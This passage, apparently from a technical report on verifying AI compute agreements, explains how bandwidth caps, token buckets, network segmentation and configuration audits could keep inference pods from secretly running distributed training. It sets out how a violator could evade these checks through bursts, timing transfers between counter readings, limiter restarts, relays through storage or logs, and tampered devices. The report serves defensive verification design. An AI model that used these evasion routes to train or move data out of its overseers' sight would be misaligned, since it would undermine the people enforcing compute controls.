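| NVIDIA SN5400 switch | 400 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 720 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA SN5600 and SN5610 switches | 800 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 720 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA SN6600 switch | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 7,200 Gb/s |
| Arista 7060X6 switches | 800 Gb/s | 10 or 100 Gb/s | 720 or 7,200 Gb/s |
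| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 network card | 400 Gb/s | 25 or 100 Gb/s | 1,800 or 7,200 Gb/s |

Two rows give alternatives because the vendors' own documents differ. Arista's *7060X6 Series* lists speeds down to 10 Gb/s, but the *7060X6 Datasheet* lists none below 100 Gb/s. For the ConnectX-8, NVIDIA's firmware notes list speeds down to 25 Gb/s, but the hardware manual lists none below 100 Gb/s for one version of the card. The card also supports 800 Gb/s over InfiniBand.

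In the best case, the rack could still move 72 Gb/s, or 9 GB/s. That is 72 times Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s per pod and 72,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart proposed. This rate would slow ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 131 GB/s by Scher and Thiergart's figures, but it is nearly 700 times the 13.1 MB/s that their low-communication run needs.

The best case is also disappearing on newer switches. According to NVIDIA's hardware manual, SN5000 switches support 1 Gb/s only on their one or two small general-purpose side ports. The lowest rate NVIDIA lists for the main ports of the SN6000 series, its newest, is 100 Gb/s. At that speed, 72 ports carry 900 GB/s, nearly seven times what the ordinary Llama run needs. Both ends of a link must run at the same speed, so the higher of their two minimums applies. For example, an SN4700 port set to 1 Gb/s cannot connect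 to a network card whose lowest speed is 25 Gb/s.

Slowing ports can also reduce bandwidth inside the pod. In a sixteen-server pod, chips reach one another through the same network cards and leaf switches that lead outside, so the only links the operator can slow without affecting that traffic are those from the leaves to the spine. The 128-GPU block in Nokia's design has 128 of these links, which would carry a total of 1.28 Tb/s at 10 Gb/s each.

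Port speed works much better as a cap when a pod has a single external port and the operator has disabled the rest. A pod with one 1 Gb/s link is at Lucid's cap and can't exceed that rate even for a millisecond. A cap as low as Scher and Thiergart's needs another mechanism, because the lowest speed setting on any switch in NVIDIA's list is 10 Mb/s, ten times their figure. That setting is on a model with 48 ordinary copper ports.

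### The token bucket

A rate limiter can cap traffic at almost any rate, whatever the speed of the port. Most use a token bucket. The limiter adds tokens to an imaginary bucket at a steady rate, r, up to a maximum of b, and each byte sent uses one token. When a packet arrives and the bucket holds too few tokens, a shaper queues the packet until enough accumulate, and a policer drops it.

This gives a simple guarantee. At the start of any interval the bucket holds at most b tokens, and over the next t seconds it gains at most r × t more. The traffic that passes in the interval therefore cannot exceed

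r·t + b.

The limiter holds the pod close to its rate over a long interval, but the burst allowance b lets the pod send briefly as fast as its port allows.

Lucid Computing's cap is 1 Gb/s averaged over 60 seconds, which permits 60 gigabits, or 7.5 GB, per minute. The cap allows the pod to send all of this in one burst. A single 400 Gb/s port could send the 7.5 GB in 0.15 seconds and then nothing for the rest of the minute. A rack with 72 ports of 800 Gb/s could send it in about a millisecond.

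"Averaged over 60 seconds" is also ambiguous. If the limiter counts each clock minute separately, a pod can use one minute's allowance at the very end and the next minute's immediately afterwards, sending 15 GB in under a third of a second on the 400 Gb/s port. A token bucket with r at 1 Gb/s and b at 7.5 GB also allows 15 GB in the worst 60 seconds, according to the formula. To guarantee no more than 7.5 GB in any 60 seconds, the parties would have to lower r or make b very small. An agreement should therefore state r and b as numbers and not rely on the word "average".

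### Choosing the window and the burst

A burst allowance adds very little to the total data transferred. At 1 Gb/s, a limiter passes 10.8 TB in a day, and a 7.5 GB burst adds less than 0.1% to that. The burst does change the timing of a violator's exchanges.

In the simplest form of DiLoCo, the chips compute for a time T, then exchange an update of size U. With no burst allowance, the chips wait while the update is sent at the capped rate r, so each round takes T + U/r. If the bucket can hold the whole update, tokens accumulate while the chips compute, and each round takes only the longer of T and U/r. A generous burst allowance therefore speeds up an unsophisticated violator by at most a factor of two, when T equals U/r. Streaming DiLoCo gets much the same speedup with no burst allowance.

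Long windows allow large bursts. Lucid mentions an hour as a possible interval. With a 1 Gb/s limit, that would let a prover send 450 GB at once, more than half of a full gradient exchange for Llama 3.1 405B. A 400 Gb/s port could send that much in nine seconds. With a month-long window, a prover could send nothing for weeks and then move 324 TB before the verifier next checked the figures.

Restarts are another reason to keep the burst small. Limiters commonly start with a full bucket, so the pod may receive another burst each time someone restarts the device or reapplies the rule. With a 7.5 GB bucket and a reset every second, the pod could send about 60 Gb/s while the stored rate remained 1 Gb/s. With a 1 MB bucket, resetting every second would add 8 Mb/s.

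The burst can't be too small either. A bucket that holds less than the largest packet never lets that packet through, and NVIDIA's Ethernet switches allow packets of up to 9,216 bytes by default. Legitimate traffic also comes in bursts, since a generated image may take a megabyte or two. Without extra burst allowance, a 1.5 MB image takes 12 milliseconds to send at 1 Gb/s, which users wouldn't notice, but 12 seconds at 1 Mb/s.

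For a 1 Gb/s cap, a verifier could reasonably allow a burst of one second's traffic, or 125 MB. Lucid's cap is already at least twice what its heaviest legitimate workload needs, so an honest operator would rarely want a larger burst. For a 1 Mb/s cap, one second's traffic is 125 KB. A burst of about 2 MB would suit users better and barely help someone exchanging updates of many gigabytes. Model loading needs its separate exception rather than a bigger burst.

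A daily total would add more protection than a shorter window. Lucid estimates that a rack serving only text needs about 5 to 6 MB/s, or roughly half a terabyte a day. Adding a limit of 1 TB a day to the pod's 1 Gb/s cap would still let the operator handle busy moments, but it would cut the maximum average rate from 125 MB/s to under 12 MB/s. That is below the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for their low-communication run. The limit would not suit a pod that handles many images, and it would still allow much more traffic than Scher and Thiergart's own cap.

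### How limits affect RDMA

Most traffic on a back-end network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory with little involvement from either processor. With RDMA, even a small rate of packet loss can waste much of a link's capacity, because many network cards respond to a loss by resending everything from the missing packet onwards.

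Operators therefore try to avoid loss altogether. Nokia's (2026) design guide for clusters of NVIDIA GPUs includes two common methods. With explicit congestion notification, switches mark packets when queues begin to grow, and the senders slow down. With priority flow control, a switch, before its memory overflows, signals its neighbour to pause one class of traffic. InfiniBand avoids most loss by design, because a sender transmits only when the receiver has reported free space.

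A policer on RDMA traffic drops whatever exceeds the rate. The network cards then resend it, and useful throughput may fall well below the cap. A shaper queues the excess instead, but only until its buffer fills. NVIDIA's SN5000 switches have 128 MB of packet memory, which one 400 Gb/s sender could fill in under three milliseconds. After that, the switch has to drop packets or pause the sender. Pauses can spread back through the network and hold up other traffic in the same class, including traffic between chips in the same pod.

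Tight caps also make long queues impractical, because the queues drain too slowly. A 128 MB queue empties in about a second at 1 Gb/s but takes 17 minutes at 1 Mb/s. A shaper on a 1 Mb/s uplink would therefore need a short queue and would have to drop the excess traffic, much as a policer does.

This matters less to an honest operator if only users' requests and the model's answers cross the uplink. They normally travel over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery, which slows down when it detects loss. An operator whose pods exchange KV cache or reach storage by RDMA would be affected much more. A violator using RDMA would be affected too, but it could switch to TCP, so the verifier shouldn't rely on RDMA's sensitivity to loss to stop training.

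### Where the limiter can sit

| Place | Precision | Usual administrator | Effect on RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Good for each port, but the cap has to cover many ports | The network team | Shaping can pause senders, and policing causes costly resending |
| Server's network card | Good for each card, if the card itself enforces the rate | Whoever has root access to the server | The card can slow RDMA at its source without loss |
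| DPU | Good for each server or tray | Whoever has root access to the DPU | Can slow RDMA at its source, if it controls the cards that carry it |
| Separate box | One figure for the whole pod, if there is no other path | Either party, or each party with its own box | Can cause loss or pauses if RDMA crosses it |

The server's operating system can also shape traffic, but this is the weakest choice. RDMA bypasses the operating system's network software, so a limit there would slow web requests but not the main training traffic. The network card's own hardware must therefore apply any limit set on the card. The prover normally administers both the servers and the switches, but often has separate teams for each, so a change to a switch may leave a record that the server team doesn't control.

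DPUs look attractive because the parties could lock the server's administrator out of them, but a DPU may carry only a small share of a server's bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that each compute tray in a Vera Rubin rack has four 1.6 Tb/s links for its GPUs and one 800 Gb/s link through the DPU. A limit on the DPU's own link would therefore miss about 89% of the tray's bandwidth, all of it on the back-end network, which training uses most.

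NVIDIA addresses this with Astra, a system that lets the DPU manage the other network cards as well. According to NVIDIA's presentation, it can enforce security policy and measure traffic at full speed without involving the server. If that works as described, one device could cover a tray's whole external connection. However, NVIDIA designed Astra to protect cloud customers from one another, and demonstrating that the DPU sees all the traffic doesn't test whether it can enforce a 1 Gb/s cap.

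Lucid proposes a separate shaper at each pod's boundary, on the uplink that carries requests in and answers out. The shaper would be standard network hardware that measures only total throughput, so nobody would have to capture the prover's data, even in encrypted form. Lucid acknowledges that a manufacturer could tamper with the hardware, but considers this risk manageable because the shaper's job is so simple.

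If the two sides don't trust each other's equipment, Lucid suggests installing two devices in series, one from each side. All traffic passes through both and the lower rate applies, so neither side can raise the cap by changing its own device. Either side can also cut off the pod by turning off its device. If a device's ports run no faster than the cap, the hardware sets the limit rather than the configuration.

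A separate box can hold the whole pod to one precise rate, but only if all its traffic goes through the box. Putting boxes on 72 links of 800 Gb/s each would be expensive and pointless when the cap is 1 Gb/s. A more practical layout would send all outside traffic through one slow link and leave the back-end network with no path out of the pod.

### Traffic that the limit misses

Many limiters apply to a class of traffic, meaning the packets that match a rule about addresses, protocols or priority labels. Packets that match no rule go into a default class, which often has no limit. AI networks commonly put RDMA in its own class, and a cap on that class would not stop a violator from sending the same gradients over TCP. Similarly, a rule written for IPv4 would miss IPv6 traffic. The safest limit applies to all traffic on the port. Any exempt traffic, such as storage or management traffic, needs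 its own cap.

Shaping a leaf switch's links to the spine does not slow traffic between two pods connected to that leaf, because the traffic never crosses those links. To slow it, the operator has to put the limit on the ports that face each pod, or on a device between the pod and the leaf.

Limits can also cover only one direction. A shaper can delay only the packets that its own device is about to send, so a typical port setting applies to outgoing traffic. In Pluribus Networks' *Port Configuration Commands*, for example, a port has an egress rate limit, which applies to traffic leaving the switch and is separate from the port's speed. On a port that faces a pod, this setting limits what the pod receives but not what it sends. To cap what the pod sends, the operator needs a policer on traffic arriving from the pod, or a shaper on the pod's side of the link.

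Pods that train together have to both send and receive data, so a cap in either direction alone slows them. But a cap only on data leaving the pods does not slow a hidden group of chips that sends new weights into them, as in the reinforcement learning scheme described earlier. A verifier should therefore set a limit for each direction.

Limits on individual ports add up. A 1 Gb/s limit on each of a rack's 72 ports allows 72 Gb/s in total, even if every limiter is precise. Amodo's prototype limits individual server trays, so a 1 Gb/s limit on each of the 18 trays in a Rubin rack would allow 18 Gb/s. The same problem can occur within a large switch. The SN6800 contains four switching chips, and a limit that covers ports on all of them works only if the chips share one count of traffic. If each chip enforced 1 Gb/s separately, the total would be 4 Gb/s.

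The simple remedy is to divide the cap, which for Lucid's design means about 14 Mb/s per GPU. But a tray that receives a batch of large images then can't use an idle tray's share, so honest users wait while most of the allowance goes unused. A single limit on a single link is the fairest for the operator and the easiest for an auditor to add up.

### Limiting traffic and counting it

A limiter stops excess traffic from crossing the uplink, while a counter only records how much crossed, so someone has to read it and act. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype mainly counts traffic. Its software reads the counters every 15 seconds and averages them over five minutes, or about 20 readings. It raises one alarm when traffic exceeds 1 MB/s and another when the total passes 2 GB in an hour.

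The rate alarm measures traffic only at the end of each 15-second period. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a violator could avoid it by timing exchanges to fall between readings, until the hourly total set off the other alarm. On their 100 Gb/s link, 2 GB takes 0.16 seconds to send. They found that a system that reads the counters every few milliseconds would be hard to build, and they recommend relying on traffic volume instead. This makes sense because a counter that only goes up still includes every byte sent between readings, though it doesn't show when each was sent.

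The hourly alarm goes off at an average of about 0.56 MB/s (2 GB an hour), roughly half the rate that triggers the other alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a 72-GPU node would need 1.4 MB/s to serve DeepSeek-R1, which would set off the hourly alarm in about 24 minutes. They chose the thresholds for a test cluster of four GPUs, so a real deployment would need new ones.

Counting has an advantage for honest operators because a mistaken threshold causes a false alarm rather than slowing the service. If image requests suddenly rise, the operator can explain the increase afterwards. Counting is weaker against a violator, who may finish one or many exchanges before anyone responds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their proposed hard limit of 1 MB/s avoids the sampling problem because it applies to every packet, whether or not anyone is taking a reading.

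Counters work well with limiters because they can show when a limiter has failed. With r at 1 Gb/s and b at 125 MB, no more than about 37.6 GB can pass in any five minutes, so if a counter on the uplink records 50 GB in that time, the limit was not in force. A low reading doesn't prove that the limit was in force, because a quiet pod with no limit would produce one too. Counters also measure only the connections they are on. The prototype's monitor covered the main Ethernet card and the links inside each server, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that a complete one would have to include every network card and the management networks.

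## Segmentation: deciding which machines may exchange data

A rate limit affects only the traffic that passes through it, so capping a pod's uplink achieves little if the pod can send data by another route. Operators close off other routes by segmentation, which divides a network so that machines in one part can't reach machines in another.

Segmentation and rate limits cannot replace each other. Segmentation blocks direct traffic between pods in different segments, but pods in the same segment can exchange data as fast as their ports allow. Because segmentation sets no rate, its rules don't need to define bursts or averaging windows.

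### Segments on Ethernet

The oldest common method is the VLAN, defined in the IEEE 802.1Q standard. An administrator assigns each switch port to a numbered VLAN, and the switch forwards traffic only between ports with the same number. When a link between switches carries several VLANs, each packet has a tag with its VLAN number so the next switch can keep the VLANs separate. The number is 12 bits long, which allows 4,094 usable VLANs.

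A VLAN's boundaries depend only on port assignments, so changing the VLAN number on a server's port moves that server into another pod's segment. A router attached to two VLANs can also pass traffic between them, and many data-centre switches are also routers.

Routing separation can keep one pod's packets from reaching another. A router finds the next hop for a packet by looking up its destination in a routing table. Virtual routing and forwarding (VRF) gives one device several independent tables and assigns each port to one of them. If a pod's table has no route to another pod's addresses, the device drops packets sent there. Nokia uses VRFs to separate customers, with all the ports of a customer's servers in that customer's VRFs.

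Separate VRFs don't guarantee isolation, because administrators can copy routes from one VRF's table to another's, which is called route leaking. In Nokia's back-end design, each leaf switch's GPU links are in a VRF, and the spine leaks routes between VRFs so that traffic can cross the cluster. An auditor who saw only the list of VRFs might wrongly conclude that these GPUs were isolated.

An overlay builds a virtual network on top of the physical one. The usual Ethernet version, VXLAN, wraps each packet inside another packet addressed to the device at the far end. A 24-bit number in the wrapper identifies the segment, which allows about 16 million segments. The switches in between forward the outer packet and don't need any information about the segments.

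NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes the overlay used by the company's Infra Controller, a program for running GPU clouds. The DPU in each server holds a separate VRF for each of the customer's virtual networks. According to NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries*, the program enforces isolation without reconfiguring the physical switches. In such a cluster, someone could change the boundaries between pods without altering any switch's settings, so an auditor would have to inspect the DPUs.

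When a server's configuration is unknown, the DPU keeps the server on an administrative network and lets it carry no customer traffic. A verifier would want this feature of the program because it blocks traffic by default when something fails. Other features weaken the separation between networks. Customers can connect two virtual networks themselves through an interface called peering, and one server can belong to several networks at once. Anyone with root access to such a server can make it forward data between those networks.

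### Access lists

VLANs and VRFs separate whole groups of machines, and access lists permit exceptions when, for example, a serving pod has to communicate with machines outside its group. Each rule in a list matches packets by properties such as source, destination and protocol, and the device normally applies the first rule that matches. A pod's list might permit connections from the load balancer and block everything else. In NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, access lists keep customers out of the management networks, and further firewall rules apply to each part of a customer's network.

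Rule order matters as much as content. A broad "permit" placed above a "block" cancels the block, which a reader who checks only that the block exists will miss. The direction of a rule is also easy to misread. Many filters are stateful, meaning that once they allow a connection they also allow the replies. In a stateful filter, a rule that lets pod A connect to pod B, but not the reverse, still lets data flow both ways.

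An ordinary access list also does not filter the contents of a permitted connection. If a rule allows encrypted web traffic from a pod to one server, the pod can send that server either an answer to a user or part of a gradient.

### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand networks have a central controller, the subnet manager, which discovers and configures the devices. It divides the network into partitions, each with a partition key. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the subnet manager gives each network card and the switch port it connects to a table of the keys the card may use.

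According to Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters, both the network card and the switch check these keys. The card's firmware restricts the server to its assigned partitions. The switch drops packets with the wrong key, both when they arrive from a server and when they leave through another port, and reports the mismatch to the subnet manager. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* adds that the separation holds regardless of how the cables run and that a misconfigured server can't bypass it.

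InfiniBand hardware and Ethernet switches both enforce segmentation in silicon, by comparing packets with a table that software fills in. NVIDIA claims in another article that InfiniBand partitions are stronger than VLANs because they are enforced in silicon, while VLANs are "software constructs", but this comparison is of little use to a verifier. Whoever controls the subnet manager decides what the InfiniBand table contains. The partition keys add no cryptographic protection either, since NVIDIA describes them as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations.

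According to the same article, each device's hard-coded identifier makes impersonation "nearly impossible". But Oracle found that someone with root access to a network card can change its identifier and so claim membership of another customer's partition. Oracle responded by recording the identifier of every card and switch at the factory and giving the subnet manager a complete map of which device belongs on which port. If a device appears on the wrong port, the subnet manager disables that link.

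### Partitions inside a rack

NVLink switches can also partition the GPUs within a rack. Ethernet and InfiniBand settings can't do this, so making a pod smaller than a rack requires NVLink partitions. According to NVIDIA's switch manual, there is no communication path between GPUs in different partitions.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how an administrator splits a 72-GPU rack in two:

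1. Log in to the rack's lead NVLink switch and delete the default partition, which contains all 72 GPUs.
2. Create two empty partitions.
3. Assign the GPUs to them, 36 each.
4. Reset the GPUs or restart the servers so that the change takes effect.

The boundary is therefore a stored setting like the others. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes how software can make the same assignments for a whole site.

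Halving a pod also halves the training it can do without its uplink. On Lucid Computing's assumptions, a full rack could reach 10^24 operations in about 40 days, so half a rack would need about 80. But half a rack would also be worse at serving users, because Lucid's example model takes up 6 TB of GPU memory. A full rack has 13.5 TB, so half a rack would have less than 1 TB left for the stored results of users' conversations.

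Older servers are harder to divide. According to Nokia, GPU vendors advise against turning off the links among the GPUs inside a server because this can cause unexpected behaviour. Nokia concludes that the network can isolate only whole servers. NVIDIA warns that NVLink partitions don't isolate storage or any other network. Two halves of a rack that no longer share NVLink can still exchange data through their back-end ports.

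### What AI clouds have tested

Cloud companies rely on these methods because they rent parts of one cluster to customers who may be competitors. Netris (2026) sells software that turns one description of a customer's boundary into Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink settings. NVIDIA says its latest InfiniBand software can set up isolation across tens of thousands of GPUs in minutes. Although this is a vendor's claim about its own product, the methods are mature enough for large clusters.

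Oracle's account is the most useful evidence because it describes the threat. Customers rent whole machines with root access, and Oracle assumes that they will attack the network. Besides the checks on keys and identifiers, Oracle gives every device its own management key, replaces those keys daily, and locks a firewall on each network card so that a customer's server can't pose as the subnet manager. It also limits how fast servers can send management packets to the subnet manager.

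These defences confine a hostile customer to its boundary, even if it has root access to the servers. They depend on the company running the subnet manager wanting the boundary to hold. In verification, the prover is usually in Oracle's position, because it runs the subnet manager, holds the management keys and writes the map of permitted devices. Experience with AI clouds is therefore evidence that segmentation works when an honest party controls it, but not that it would restrain the party in control.

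Clouds also don't need to block everything a verifier cares about. They protect customers from one another, but two customers who wanted to cooperate could agree to share files. Pods belonging to one prover could cooperate in the same way.

### Indirect paths through shared services

Two pods in different partitions can still run DiLoCo if they share a storage system, even if every access list blocks traffic between them. Each pod writes its update to a file. Another machine reads the files, averages them and writes the new weights back, and each pod loads the result. No packet travels from one pod to the other, so this breaks no partition or access-list rule.

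InfiniBand has this arrangement built in. A device can be a full or limited member of a partition, and limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. This is useful for shared services. Oracle, for example, makes every server a limited member of the partition that contains the subnet manager, so servers can reach the manager but not one another. If an operator connected pods to a storage server in the same way, the pods would look separate, but the storage server could relay all data between them.

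Storage is the obvious relay because it's built to move large amounts of data, and NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* names it as the main user of the front-end network. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 rack uses that network to reach management and orchestration systems, remote storage, other parts of the data centre and the internet, and any of these could act as a relay. For example, pods that send logs to the same server can exchange data by writing it in their logs, if they can also read from that server. Two pods with open internet access can exchange data through any outside server that both can reach.

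The request router is the hardest service to remove, because serving depends on it. Software outside the pods can collect one pod's answer and include it in a request to another. Random request routing makes it inefficient to reach a particular pod, but Lucid Computing points out that answers go straight back to whoever sent the request, so outside software can collect data from all the pods efficiently. Delivery becomes more efficient as more pods can use the same data, and every pod in a DiLoCo run can use the same average. Protection against DiLoCo training therefore has to come from the cap and from pods too small to hold the whole model.

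Relays can also be undeclared. O'Gara and colleagues describe a violator that tampers with a few devices and uses them to pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. If tampering is expensive, this costs far less than tampering with every chip.

### Adding up the paths

Counting capacity at the pod's boundary is safer than trying to list and block every possible relay. A verifier will usually miss a relay, but relayed data still has to leave one pod and enter another. A pod's real limit is therefore the total capacity of all permitted paths across its boundary, which the parties should calculate separately for incoming and outgoing data.

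In this example, the operator of a rack of 18 compute trays has disabled all the back-end ports and shaped the rack's front-end traffic to 1 Gb/s in total, which matches Lucid's cap. But each tray still has a 100 Gb/s port for storage and, as in NVIDIA's design, a 1 Gb/s port for management. The table shows the rack's capacity in each direction and how much remains as the operator closes more ports.

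| Path | Storage ports open | Storage ports disabled | Management ports also disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end ports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-end link, shaped | 1 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |
| Storage, 18 × 100 Gb/s | 1,800 Gb/s | 0 | 0 |
| Management, 18 × 1 Gb/s | 18 Gb/s | 18 Gb/s | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,819 Gb/s** | **19 Gb/s** | **1 Gb/s** |
| Multiple of the 13.1 MB/s training run | about 17,000 | about 180 | about 10 |

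The rack's actual limit is about 1.8 Tb/s (225 GB/s), even though the operator can truthfully say that the back-end network is off and the uplink is capped at 1 Gb/s. Scher and Thiergart calculated that each pod needed 131 GB/s in ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, so the violator wouldn't need a low-communication method. A full uncompressed update of 812 GB would leave the rack in under four seconds.

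The storage ports in the example are slow by current standards. In NVIDIA's reference design, each GB200 tray has two 400 Gb/s cards on the network that serves both users and storage, or 14.4 Tb/s per rack. Each GB300 tray has one, or 7.2 Tb/s per rack.

The second column is easier to overlook. Eighteen slow management ports and the front-end link can together carry 19 times Lucid's cap. The management ports count in full only if software on a tray can pass data through its management controller, but a cautious verifier would assume it can until someone shows otherwise. The same question applies to the rack's NVLink switches, since administrators log in to them over a network.

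The rule gives an upper limit. Capacities of parallel paths add up, but a path made of links in series is only as fast as its slowest link. If the storage system could accept only 400 Gb/s, the trays could not write to it any faster. But that limit doesn't reduce the rack's total if the storage switch would also forward traffic directly between racks. The verifier can use the lower figure only after checking that all the traffic must pass through the bottleneck.

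### How small the permitted set can be

The smallest workable set of connections is probably one link that carries requests in and answers out. Lucid calls a pod restricted this way a "pure inference appliance". Model weights, software updates and monitoring data could share the link, as long as the parties accept slow loading or make an exception for loading. A rack doesn't need remote storage while it serves, because each tray in NVIDIA's design can hold up to eight data drives, enough to keep copies of a model inside the pod.

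Operators lose conveniences they now take for granted, such as running tools inside the pod. A pod that searches the web or queries a customer's database has to connect to many outside addresses. An access list covering them would be long or very permissive, so the tools have to run outside. Lucid also lists interactive debugging, installing software packages when needed, and direct access to data stores among the things that would have to move out of the pod. Serving customised models made with LoRA should be easier to keep.

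Shared caches are harder to give up. An operator may want to store the intermediate results of each conversation where every pod can read them, so that any pod can continue the conversation without reprocessing the whole text. But a store that every pod can read and write would also let pods exchange training updates. A private cache in each pod is safe, but random routing removes most of its benefit.

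Splitting one model's serving across racks causes the largest conflict. Even after reduction, the KV cache traffic is about 18 Gb/s. Adding it to a 1 Gb/s uplink brings the pod's total to 19 Gb/s, the same as leaving all the management ports open.

The operator could instead draw the boundary around both racks, making one pod of 144 GPUs. By Lucid's figures, that pod could reach 10^24 operations in about 20 days without using its uplink. The parties also have to keep such groups closed. If rack A may exchange data with B, and B with C, then A can reach C through B, and a chain of pairs that each seem harmless can connect the whole cluster.

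### Cables and settings

Physical segmentation puts pods on separate switches with no cable between them. It is easier to check than a switch setting, because an inspector can trace the cables by eye without knowing the switch vendor's software or trusting the prover's reports.

The inspector has to take much more on trust to accept logical separation. The VLAN and VRF assignments must be right on every device, with no leaked routes and no access rule that cancels another. No server may belong to two segments and forward traffic between them. NVIDIA's Infra Controller enforces isolation differently on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, and operators have to configure and verify each one separately. Its InfiniBand guarantees also depend on a secured subnet manager, which administrators have to set up themselves. Software can compute which machines can reach each other from all these settings,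 but the result is reliable only if the settings it receives are accurate.

Physical separation can also fail. A server connected to two switches links their networks even if no cable runs between the switches. Large clusters have thousands of cables, and a violator might hide one or use a radio link. Lucid therefore proposes that inspectors open the GPU machines at least once to look for undeclared network components, especially wireless ones. It also proposes securing the network equipment with cameras, enclosures and random inspections.

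A second total, the capacity the pod's cables would have if every setting changed, shows how much of a limit depends on settings. In the example rack, only the 1 Gb/s link is permitted, but the disabled back-end ports alone could carry 28.8 Tb/s if they are the four 400 Gb/s ports per tray of NVIDIA's GB200 design. Unplugging the back-end, storage and management cables would leave one link and one shaper to check. Someone would then have to reconnect 72 cables on each rack to restore the back-end network, possibly in view of a camera.

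## How an auditor would read the settings

Unplugging a cable removes the need to check its settings, but a pod needs some cables to serve users, and operators will want others for loading models and repairing machines. For each link that stays connected, an auditor has to collect settings from many devices and work out what they allow together. The first difficulty is that a single device holds several versions of its settings.

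### Five versions of one setting

Suppose an auditor asks how fast a pod's uplink port may send. The answer could come from any of five layers:

| Layer | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Approved design | The limits the parties agreed on, in a document kept outside the device |
| Saved configuration | The settings the device will load when it next starts |
| Running configuration | The settings administrators have currently given the device |
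| Operational state | The settings the device reports it is using, with its status and traffic counts |
| Chip rules | The entries in the switching chip that decide what happens to each packet |

*Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018), also known as RFC 8342, defines the three middle layers. It is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules. It calls each store of settings a datastore and describes two more. The candidate datastore holds draft changes that don't yet affect the device. The intended datastore holds the running configuration after the device has filled in templates and removed anything marked inactive.

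These layers can disagree when nobody is cheating:

- An engineer tightens a cap and forgets to save it. The port obeys the new cap until the device restarts, and then the old one returns.
- Some devices let administrators mark settings as inactive. An inactive shaper still appears in the running configuration, but the device ignores it.
- A configuration can refer to hardware that isn't installed. Those settings stay in the running configuration and never reach the operational state.
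- Changes take time to apply. For a while, the operational state can contain parts of both the old and the new configuration.
- A port with no set speed negotiates one with the device at the other end, so the operational state shows a speed that no administrator typed.

The standard helps with the last case by asking devices to label each operational value with its origin, such as the configuration, a default, or negotiation with another system. A value's origin can also be a setting that another system supplied while the device was running. Such settings disappear at a restart and are never part of the saved configuration, so an auditor who read only configuration files would miss a cap that another system had raised.

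Under the standard, a missing value means that the device is not using the setting, unless the device has left out that whole kind of setting because it can't report it accurately. The auditor should therefore check whether a device can report shapers at all before concluding that a port has none.

RFC 8342 describes what a device's software reports, which may differ from what the chip enforces. A chip may support only certain rates and round the configured cap to the nearest one. It also holds a limited number of access rules, and when its table is full, a rule in the running configuration may never reach the chip. Many switches have diagnostic commands that print the chip's tables, but the format varies by vendor, and the auditor may need the vendor's help to read it.

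The operational state and the chip rules show the current limit, and the saved configuration shows the limit that will apply after a power cut. An auditor should compare each of these layers with the approved design, because two layers can match and both be wrong.

### Collecting the settings

The simplest method is to log in to each device, or watch the operator do so, and save the output of its commands. This can show the settings at every layer, including the chip's tables. But the output is text meant for people, and its format differs between vendors and sometimes between software versions, so a program needs a separate parser for each format.

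SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, dates from the 1980s and works on almost any network device. It identifies each value by a number in a standard catalogue. It reports port speeds and traffic counts well but is much weaker on shapers and access lists, which often appear only in a vendor's own additions to the catalogue.

NETCONF is a protocol for reading and changing settings. It works with YANG, a language that describes how the data is arranged, so a program can find a port's speed in the same place on every device that uses the same YANG model. *NETCONF Extensions to Support the Network Management Datastore Architecture* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2019) added an operation for retrieving data from the datastores defined in RFC 8342. On a device that supports it, an auditor can request a shaper's settings from both the running configuration and the operational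 state, and a program can list the differences.

gNMI, a newer protocol from a group of network operators called OpenConfig, also uses YANG models and separates configured values from values in use. It can send a continuous stream of updates, which is more useful for monitoring than for a single audit.

| Method | Port speed | Shapers | VLANs | Access lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command output | Configured and actual | Configured, and often the chip's rate | Port assignments | Full rules, in order |
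| SNMP | Actual, with traffic counts | Usually only through vendor additions | Port assignments on most switches | Usually only through vendor additions |
| NETCONF with YANG | Configured and actual | Depends on the vendor's model | Port assignments | Full rules, in order |
| gNMI | Configured and actual | Depends on the vendor's model | Port assignments | Full rules, if the device supports the model |

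The auditor also has to query the subnet manager and any DPUs that enforce the boundaries between pods. All four methods rely on answers from software that the prover administers, so better collection makes an audit more complete but does not make it harder for the prover to give false answers.

### Working out what the whole network permits

Whether pod A can send data to pod B depends on the VLANs, routes and access lists on every device between them, so no single file shows the answer. Researchers have built software to combine these settings.

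*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a packet's header, the part that carries its addresses and labels, as a plain string of bits. A pattern with wildcards stands for many headers, so 10xxxxxx stands for every eight-bit header that begins with 10. The paper models each device as a function that takes a set of headers arriving at one port and gives the set that leaves by each other port, including any changes the device makes to the headers.

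To test whether pod A can reach pod B, the software starts with every possible header at A's port and applies each device's function in turn. Suppose the first switch permits 10xxxxxx and the next permits x01xxxxx. A header must match both, so 101xxxxx gets through. If the second switch permitted only 11xxxxxx, the two patterns would conflict at the second bit and nothing would pass. If no headers remain on any route to B, no packet from A can reach it. This method covers every possible packet, which would be impractical with test packets.

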